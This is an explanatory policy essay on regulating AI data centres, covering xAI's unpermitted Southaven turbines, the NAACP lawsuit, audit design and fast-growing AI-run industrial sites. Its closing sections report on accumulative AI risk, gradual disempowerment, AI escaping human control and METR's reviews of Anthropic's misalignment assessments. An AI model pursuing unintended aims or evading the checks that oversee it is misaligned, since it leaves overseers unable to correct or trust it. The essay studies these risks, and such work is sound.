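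The 1,700 tons is the most the turbines could emit, not a measured amount. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by one of the groups representing the NAACP, also lists up to 19 tons a year of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, and puts the plant half a mile from homes. The allegations grew as the plant did, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a figure of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

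The word "mobile" matters because the Clean Air Act requires manufacturers of cars, lorries and portable machinery to meet emission standards, while owners of fixed plants need permits. Treating turbines as mobile might be reasonable if there were manufacturers' standards for them, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has yet to adopt the standards on which a new exemption for portable turbines depends, according to *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* by the consultancy Trinity Consultants. Until it does, a turbine labelled mobile would be subject to neither a permit nor a manufacturer's standard. Federal rules also define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle "for portability".

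xAI's best argument is that it asked the regulator and relied on the answer. This is a good reason to reduce a penalty, but a weaker one for leaving the plant without a permit, since the neighbours breathe the same exhaust whoever made the mistake.

The permanent plant gives some idea of what a permit can achieve. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for Southaven in early 2026, with a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, citing xAI's application, reports that the turbines could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year. That is about 1.1 tons per megawatt. The 27 temporary turbines, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, could emit as much as 3.4 tons per megawatt of nitrogen oxides alone. The permit does much less to limit greenhouse gases, since the new plant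 could emit more than 6 million tons of them a year.

The NAACP and local groups appealed that permit as well. The Mississippi Permit Board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

### Citizen suits, and who may stop one

The NAACP could sue because Congress let private parties enforce the Clean Air Act when regulators do not. Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) explains that section 304 of the Act allows "any person" to sue over a breach of an emission standard or limitation. The challenger must first notify the government, and cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13 and sued on April 14, after the minimum wait of 60 days.

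The NAACP wants the court to stop xAI's turbines until they have permits and controls, and to impose penalties. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). If the court counted the whole plant as one violation, the penalty would be about $10 for each megawatt-hour the 27 turbines could generate, which a company in a hurry might accept as a fuel cost. If it counted each turbine separately, the penalty could exceed $280 per megawatt-hour.

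In June 2026 the US Department of Justice asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and then have it dismissed (*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). It argued that the power to enforce federal law belongs to the executive branch, and that the penalties would go to the US Treasury, not the NAACP. It also said that cutting off the turbines would threaten AI work that supports military operations. It did not argue that the turbines were legal. In July the department added EPA's administrator to the motion. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes the earlier omission as an apparent mistake.

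There is a reasonable case for letting the government decide, because regulators have to choose which violations matter most and a private group may have other priorities. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* cites the Supreme Court's 1987 statement that such suits should "supplement rather than to supplant governmental action". But the Act already protects the government's role by letting it block a citizen suit if it prosecutes the violation itself. The department wanted to block the suit without prosecuting anyone. If it could, citizen suits would fail in the cases Congress created them for, where officials have decided not to act.

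Judge Debra Brown took a similar view of the statute. She ruled on October 19 that EPA's administrator could join the case but could not end it over the plaintiffs' objection, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking the court to declare that the government has that power.

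On October 30 she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, and that citizen suits do not take over the president's powers. She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but said that this position did not bind the court. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). But the exemption was central to the company's defence, so its case is now much weaker unless a higher court disagrees.

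Neighbours can also sue under ordinary nuisance law. In June 2026, three Southaven residents sued over noise on behalf of a proposed class of more than 10,000 people, according to WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Court*. The law firm's survey found no noise case against a data centre that had reached trial. In Oregon, an Amazon subsidiary agreed to pay $20.5 million over nitrate in groundwater but denied contributing to the contamination. Such suits can compensate people, but they usually begin after the harm, and each plaintiff must show who caused it, which is difficult when many sources have polluted the same aquifer.

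### How "temporary" can last

The state's exemption applied a 12-month limit to each turbine, not to the site. The site could therefore run for up to 12 months after its last turbine arrived. Nothing limited when that turbine could arrive, so the exemption had no fixed end.

On July 30, 2026, the state and xAI agreed on dates for retiring all 69 turbines. Rozier reports that 13 may run past their 12 months, three of them by up to five months, because suppliers delayed the permanent turbines. The newest temporary turbines may stay until July 2027. Each trailer may have been temporary, but Southaven will have had pollution from unpermitted turbines for almost two years, followed by pollution from a permanent gas plant.

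In January 2026, EPA's rule *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* created a category with looser standards for turbines in temporary use. The category covers turbines that burn up to 850 million British thermal units of fuel an hour. At 35% efficiency, a turbine at that limit could generate about 87 megawatts, enough for a fairly large data centre. According to Mondaq's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*, a law-firm bulletin, temporary turbines burning gas must keep nitrogen oxides to 25 parts per million, and their owners have far fewer monitoring and reporting duties.

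The rule has two good safeguards. A turbine that stays longer than 24 months loses its temporary status for the whole period, so an owner who keeps it a month too long may have been breaking the rules since the first day. Owners also cannot restart the clock by replacing one temporary turbine with another, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). Both safeguards are much stronger than Mississippi's approach. However, where the number of turbines is growing, as it did at Southaven from 18 to 69, an owner might describe a new turbine as an addition rather than a replacement. Regulators could prevent this with a single clock and emissions total for each site, both starting with the first turbine. Under such a 12-month limit, the Southaven exemption would have ended in August 2026.

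Reduced monitoring is a mistake for large groups of turbines, though it makes sense for a single turbine that keeps a hospital running for a month. A regulator needs hourly records to know whether dozens of turbines run as briefly and cleanly as their owner promised.

### What operators must report

The EU has the most general reporting duty. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report every year on their electricity, water, waste heat and renewable energy. The public gets only totals, since the figures for individual sites are confidential.

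The system relies heavily on two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a perfect score is 1. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*, argue that both scores can improve while the burden on the surroundings grows. The table shows this for a hypothetical site that expands. The site starts at the EU averages they cite, and its later PUE is the average they give for larger sites.

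| | Before expansion | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing load | 100 megawatts | 400 megawatts |
| PUE | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| Total load | 136 megawatts | 484 megawatts |
| WUE | 0.58 litres per kilowatt-hour | 0.40 litres per kilowatt-hour |
| Water used in a year | 508 million litres | 1,402 million litres |

The ratios can also worsen when a site becomes more efficient. If the first site bought servers that used 20% less electricity, and its cooling plant used the same amount as before, its total load would fall from 136 to 116 megawatts, but its PUE would worsen from 1.36 to 1.45.

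Onitiu and colleagues go further and argue that the pursuit of good scores encourages companies to build larger sites. They illustrate this but do not measure it, and demand for AI is a simpler explanation for the growth. Their proposals do not depend on that claim. They want operators to show the trade-offs between power and water, to compare savings against a baseline that accounts for local water stress, and to track whether the savings last.

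The United States has no equivalent general duty, and state rules differ widely. Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose their backup generators, mainly so that the grid operator can call on them in an emergency. Minnesota and Virginia collect annual reports from large users who pump their own water, but when a data centre buys water from a town, its use is counted only as part of the town's total. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made data centres report their water use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

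Air permits fill part of the gap. Many require operators to log each generator's running hours, though the log may stay at the site until an inspector asks for it. Large sources must report breaches twice a year and certify once a year whether they have complied. Many grid power stations must also measure their emissions continuously under the federal Acid Rain Program, and EPA publishes the hourly data. Arnold & Porter report that EPA issued guidance in July 2026 excluding from the program "islanded" plants, which serve data centres without connecting to the grid. The public will therefore have less emissions data for a new islanded gas plant than for an older grid-connected plant of the same size.

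### An audit of a whole buildout

A useful audit would start by comparing each site with the figures officials relied on to approve it. The trigger levels below are illustrative, and officials would need to set actual levels for each place.

| Record for each site | Frequency | Compare with | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from the grid and from on-site power | Hourly | The largest load assessed | Any month more than 10% above it |
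| Water taken and returned, by source | Daily | The forecast for the driest months | A dry month more than 10% above it |
| Running hours of each engine, with the reason | Every run | The hours assumed in the exhaust study | Twice those hours in a year |
| Emissions | Hourly for on-site power; fuel records and tests for backup engines | Predicted emissions, and pollution at the nearest homes | 10% above the prediction, or any breach of a health limit |
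| Noise at the nearest homes | Continuously, with nights separate | The predicted night-time level | 3 decibels above it for a month |

The auditor would then add up the sites' figures by river basin or aquifer, by air basin and by grid region. For grid electricity, the auditor would multiply each hour's use by that hour's marginal emission factor. Memphis and Southaven would share one total across the state line, covering 15 permanent turbines in Tennessee, 41 in Mississippi and any temporary ones that remained.

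The totals need their own triggers, because they can exceed a limit while every operator stays within its tolerance. Suppose farms and a town pump 8 billion litres a year from the aquifer that can supply 10 billion, and officials approve six data centres that are each forecast to use 0.3 billion, for a total of 9.8 billion. In a dry year, each data centre uses 0.32 billion, which is 7% above its forecast, and the farms and town pump 8.2 billion. No data centre has reached its 10% trigger, but the total is 10.12 billion litres, which is over the aquifer's limit.

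Officials could stop granting new permits when pumping reaches 95% of the limit, and require cuts when it passes 100%. In this example, the total would return to 10 billion if each of the six data centres used about 6% less. It would be fairer to share the cut with the farms and the town, since they also pumped more than expected, but officials could do this only if the law lets them change those users' pumping rights.

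Officials can reopen a permit without closing the site. The operator might first have 30 days to explain the difference, since a heatwave or a broken meter may account for it. If the excess continued, the operator would have to fix it or reduce its load, and if it could do neither, officials would assess the site again using its actual figures. The 30 days should not apply to a breach of a health limit. The original permit should set out this sequence, because the law of December 2026 makes completed federal permits hard to change. Enforcing a condition that the developer accepted at the start should be much easier to defend than adding one later.

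The same comparison can help developers. If a site uses half the water in its forecast for several years, officials could release some of the water they had reserved for it and approve another project. A plantwide limit on emissions would also simplify the audit, since the auditor would need to check only one total for all the engines.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Operators can reasonably object to publishing everything in the table. Hourly electricity use might reveal to a competitor when a company was training a new model and roughly how much computing it used. The auditor needs the hourly figures, but monthly totals for each site and immediate notice of any breach could be enough for the public. Emissions deserve less protection. The Clean Air Act bars companies from withholding emission data from the public as trade secrets, and factories have operated under this rule for decades.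 After the dispute in The Dalles, Google began publishing annual water use for individual data centres, which suggests that disclosing such figures is not especially harmful to a business.

Security is a better reason for hiding a site's wiring or customers than for hiding its annual water use. It is also hard to see why military work would require secrecy about nitrogen oxide levels in nearby neighbourhoods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the power level of every commercial reactor each day, although reactors are among the most heavily guarded sites in the country. The EU exempts data centres from its disclosure rules if they exclusively serve defence or civil protection. A site with only some military customers could use a security-cleared auditor and publish its totals after a delay.

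An audit would add little to the costs of a large campus. A campus that draws a steady 500 megawatts uses about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year, so a $1 million annual audit would add about 23 cents per megawatt-hour, or less than 0.4% of the electricity bill at $60 per megawatt-hour. The same audit would be excessive for a 5-megawatt data centre, which could report its own meter readings and face occasional random checks. Those readings would still have to count towards the regional totals, because otherwise developers would have another reason to build many small sites.

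### Who should pay the auditor

Operators should pay for audits, since auditing is a cost of their business, but they should not choose the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For about half of the 473 plants in the study, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met its limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

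The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say which mattered most, and Gujarat's factories differ greatly from an American data centre. But in both settings, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and the researchers removed that incentive.

A state could charge each data centre an annual fee based on its capacity and put the money in a fund to pay for audits. US law already requires large air polluters to pay fees that support the permit system, and Vantage is paying for Wisconsin's statewide study. An office that had no part in approving the sites would assign the auditors. A state auditor would be a good choice, because Victoria's auditor-general revealed how little of Melbourne's promised grassland the state had bought. Operators could correct factual errors before publication, but they could not dismiss the auditor or withhold the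 fee.

The permitting agency should not run the audit by itself, because it may defend its own decisions. In Southaven, an honest auditor would have had to question the regulator's exemption as well as xAI's turbines. The auditor should therefore publish the site totals and the comparison with the original predictions when it sends them to the agency. If the agency then did nothing, residents would have the evidence they need for a citizen suit.

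## Industrial sites run by AI

Autonomous industrial AI refers to AI systems that run industrial facilities, and may expand or redesign them, with few human decisions along the way. Companies already use AI to run parts of plants, and some researchers expect AI systems to later design and build new ones, but nobody has built an industry that expands itself. These systems can make audits harder, because an auditor can compare a site with its permit only if the site stays roughly the same between visits, and software that runs a plant may adjust it every few minutes.

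### What AI already runs

In 2018 Google let software from its DeepMind laboratory control the cooling at several of its data centres. Every five minutes the software reads thousands of sensors, predicts how much energy different settings would use, and picks the lowest-energy option within safety limits. A local controller checks each instruction, and staff can take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

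In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention, and the plant adopted it permanently the following year. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robots to assemble other robots in its factories for more than two decades, and has left them unattended for up to 30 days at a time.

These figures come from the companies, which had reason to publicise them. In each case, people still decided the plant's purpose, its size and the limits within which the machines operated. At JSR's plant, for example, the software could open valves but could not expand the plant by ordering a second column.

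### The forecast of self-expanding industry

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if AI could do physical work as well as office work. They expect growth to speed up in stages, though they call their paper a rough research note.

| Stage | Estimated growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | A one-off rise of about 10 times in physical output | Average workers and firms approach the best ones, and many office workers move to manual jobs |
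| Robots build factories that build more robots | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first | AI labour is cheap and abundant, but physical technology is no better than today's |
| Technology nears its physical limits | Doubling in days or weeks | Machines can multiply about as fast as fruit flies or rats |

The one-year figure is based on two estimates. The first uses US manufacturing in 2022, which added value equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all that value were invested in more of them, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to one year or less. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. This estimate is longer once it includes the expense of building new factories quickly, and shorter again because AI would replace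 the engineers' paid work.

The estimate is less firm than the table suggests. The note's appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that production of some popular goods, such as solar panels and smartphones, has doubled about every two years.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the stock of robots doubled once a year at first, and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the stock, then after about six years the stock would be some 260,000 times its original size and doubling in less than a week. The forecast therefore depends heavily on nothing running short. They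 argue that industry has usually found substitutes for scarce materials, but concede that one kind of equipment that improved slowly could hold back all the rest. Data-centre developers already face a similar constraint when they wait years for a grid connection.

Some critics think the estimates are too low. In the discussion of *The industrial explosion* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why the breeding speed of animals should limit machines that a superintelligent AI could design. David Manheim objected that the best workers may be many times better than average, in which case AI direction could raise output much more than tenfold. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in this kind of growth. If they did, democracies would face pressure to drop their reviews.

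Speed is a problem for regulators whether or not they accept any of this. xAI's plant at Southaven went from 18 turbines to 69 in 11 months, doubling about every six months, with human managers and ordinary suppliers.

### A two-year review of a site that doubles every year

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts when officials begin a two-year review, and its owner doubles its power use every year. The site will draw 200 megawatts after one year and 400 when the officials decide. More generally, if a site's power use doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) during a review that lasts R years.

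| Time the site takes to double | Load after a two-year review (megawatts) | Share of that load added during the review | Time left once the site reaches 80% of a local limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 126 | 21% | 23 months |
| 2 years | 200 | 50% | 8 months |
| 1 year | 400 | 75% | 4 months |
| 6 months | 1,600 | 94% | 2 months |

If a site doubled in size every year, a two-year review would describe a site a quarter the size of the one that existed when the report was finished. A warning at 80% of the limit might leave enough time in an ordinary industrial district, but here it would give officials about four months to act. To finish the review before the site reached the limit, they would have to start when it was using 25% of that limit.

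If growth accelerated as in the three-doublings example, a two-year review that began after three years would span five doublings, and the site would be 32 times as large at the end of the review as at the start.

These figures assume that the owner may keep building during the review. Most laws forbid this for a project that needs approval. Under those laws, the site would stay at 100 megawatts and, over the two years, use less than half the electricity it would have used had it kept growing. The owner would bear the cost of the delay. The case for faster permitting would therefore be much stronger for such a site than for a campus that takes five years to build anyway.

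Officials could approve a maximum size in advance, as English planners do, but a fast-growing site would soon reach it. This site would reach an 800-megawatt limit in three years, or in three weeks if its doubling time fell to a week.

A limit based on what the local aquifer or air basin can take works better, but it needs enforcement that keeps pace with the site's growth. A water main of fixed size, or a grid connection that trips at 400 megawatts, would stop the growth even if no official had noticed it. The site's own wells and engines would need similar controls.

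The arithmetic applies to any site that grows at these rates. Applying it to industrial sites run by AI is an argument by analogy, since none exist.

### The design, the operator and the chance to object

A controller that adjusts its settings every five minutes makes about 105,000 changes a year. Officials could not review them all, and they don't need to, because permits have always left routine adjustments to the operator. But assessors base their predictions on how people normally run a plant, which is often well within the permit's limits, and an AI controller may run it differently.

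Software that minimises cost will not necessarily run a site the way its environmental assessor expected. A controller that can earn money by selling power on expensive afternoons might run the backup engines for most of their permitted hours, even if the assessor expected staff to start them only in a power cut. Software set to save electricity might evaporate more water if the permit does not limit water use. Officials should therefore assess the impact of the most intensive operation the permit allows, and set a limit for every harm that matters. These conclusions are inferred from how optimisation works, since there is little public evidence on how AI controllers have affected neighbours.

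Several controllers can also cause harm that none of them would cause alone. Suppose ten campuses each run their engines for 50 hours a year. If their AI controllers choose those hours independently, there is about a 5% chance that any of the other nine campuses will be running its engines when one starts. If all ten controllers respond to the same electricity price, all ten campuses will run their engines in the same 50 hours. The annual total is unchanged, but the exhaust in each of those hours is ten times what one campus emits. A yearly cap would not prevent this, so the air basin would need an hourly one.

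Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in prices at German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. An assessor who looked at one station's software would have found no harm to drivers. The study shows that separate algorithms can produce a cumulative effect without any agreement between their owners, though it doesn't show that industrial controllers would behave in the same way.

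Who counts as the operator is a smaller problem, because AI systems cannot hold permits and a company therefore remains responsible for what its software does. But the company's managers may not know what changed or why, and one supplier's update could alter many plants at once. A permit could require the company to name a responsible person, log software versions, and be able to restore the previous version.

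Shared software also complicates the rules against splitting one project into several. US air rules count neighbouring plants together only if they are under common control. A supplier whose software sets how the engines run at both plants arguably controls both, though a regulator could reasonably disagree if each owner can switch the software off.

The time the public has to object is set in days, however fast a site grows. Challengers now have 150 days to sue over a US federal approval. In that time, a site that doubles in size every year would grow by a third, and one that doubles every month would grow about thirtyfold. The Southaven plant kept adding turbines after the NAACP sued. A court could keep up only if it could halt growth while hearing the case.

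### Rules for changes after approval

Several laws already require a new review when an approved thing changes enough. They differ in what they count as a change.

| Rule | What triggers a new review | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Modification" under the US Clean Air Act | A physical change, or a change in the method of operation, that increases emissions | Longer hours or higher output from the same equipment, which the rules for major sources exclude unless a permit forbids them |
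| Changes and extensions under the EU's environmental assessment directive | A change that by itself meets the size limit for a listed project; officials screen smaller changes that may do significant harm | A series of small extensions, if officials screen each one alone |
| "Substantial modification" under the EU AI Act | A change the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, if it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose | Environmental harm from an update that leaves compliance and purpose unchanged |

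The AI Act applies this rule to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that only saves energy in a cooling plant probably falls outside that category. Even for high-risk systems, the Act mainly regulates matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Suppose a software update doubles a data centre's water use, but the total stays within the centre's water permit. The update adds no emissions and does not extend the building, and the software still does the job its provider described. None of the three rules would clearly require a new review.

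Under the AI Act, a provider whose system keeps learning can describe the planned changes at the start, and those changes then need no new assessment. An environmental permit could similarly list what the software may alter, such as fan speeds and the order in which engines start, and what it may not, such as the number of engines. The permit could also limit the site's total emissions. Under air rules, a plantwide limit already lets an owner change equipment freely as long as emissions stay within a fixed total, and the same approach would work for water and noise.

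### Social harms from many AI systems

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that harm to society could build up the way pollution does. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by one extremely capable AI with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses weaken institutions until an ordinary shock brings them down. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

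*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over that work, companies and states will have less reason to care what people want. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because each employer or ministry that adopts AI may be making a sensible choice, and those that refuse may lose out to competitors.

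In one respect, the reasoning from environmental law also applies to hiring software. An employer that says its own software affects only 1% of jobs is making the same small-share argument that California judges rejected for ozone. Employers' separate choices can combine to exclude the same people everywhere. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about one in a thousand people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all of them. If the employers all use the same model and it scores people consistently, that share rises to half.

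The analogy becomes weaker when officials have to measure the total and decide how much is too much.

| | An aquifer | Human influence over the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Litres a year | None that covers the whole |
| Threshold | The level of pumping at which springs fail | None agreed |
| Location | The edges of the aquifer | Much of the world |
| Each user's contribution | A meter reading | Hard to separate from trade, ageing and government policy |

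Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no external reference point for measuring how well a society serves its people. They propose indicators such as the share of national income that goes to AI systems and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Labour's share of the US economy, an existing indicator, has stayed near 60% for over a century. A fall to 50% would be a warning, but nobody can say whether people would lose their influence at 50%, at 20% or at all, because people also have influence as shareholders and voters. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds as an open research question, and Kasirzadeh leaves the threshold values to later work.

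The judges in the Hanford case could reject the developer's argument because the valley already exceeded a numerical standard for ozone. Without a similar standard for cumulative social harm, an official could cite that harm to refuse almost any use of AI, or dismiss that harm every time.

Without a location, there is also no obvious authority in charge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event, so that much of the work of managing it falls downstream, in areas such as income support. Kasirzadeh proposes that a network of bodies monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This seems more practical than asking each developer to predict how democracy will change.

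These accounts may also be wrong about where things are heading. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both for including only feedback that worsens the harm, and for describing a society that slides towards disaster without organised resistance. The moratoria and lawsuits over data centres support this criticism, since residents began to resist within a few years of the boom. But people may be slower to organise against a gradual loss of influence than against a turbine they can see from the road, especially if they are getting richer.

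The argument for accumulative risk is therefore by analogy, supported so far by a few narrower findings such as the German petrol study. Public bodies could start with harms that can be measured in a particular place, such as repeated rejections in one job market or rising electricity bills in one county.

### Outsiders who check a developer's own assessment

AI developers already write one kind of assessment of their own products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents claims and evidence about the risk of catastrophe from the company's models. It covers misalignment (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Like a project developer's environmental study, it comes from the party with the most information and the most to lose from a bad result. Anthropic also sets the thresholds, and the report records changes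 to two of them since the previous edition.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed parts of these reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the safeguards or the alignment training justified the same confidence, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An environmental reviewer might similarly find that a river is healthy only because a factory has not yet reached full production.

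Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and called their own work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither.

An earlier review shows that even limited checking can be useful. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

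Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check that disagreement without the redacted evidence.

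An AI auditor also has less to check than a power plant inspector. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. METR therefore has to judge whether an argument is convincing, while an inspector at Southaven can compare a turbine's exhaust with a permit limit.

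In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. The objection about authority is the strongest. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and an Australian mining company cannot decline review by the national scientific committee on water. METR's published disagreements suggest that it is willing to criticise Anthropic, but they do not guarantee that METR will still have access next year.

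METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising for addressing misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. Developers use models internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all, so a review tied to release can come too late. Periodic reviews would catch more of this internal use, but each would cover only one company, and the social harms that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe would come from many companies.
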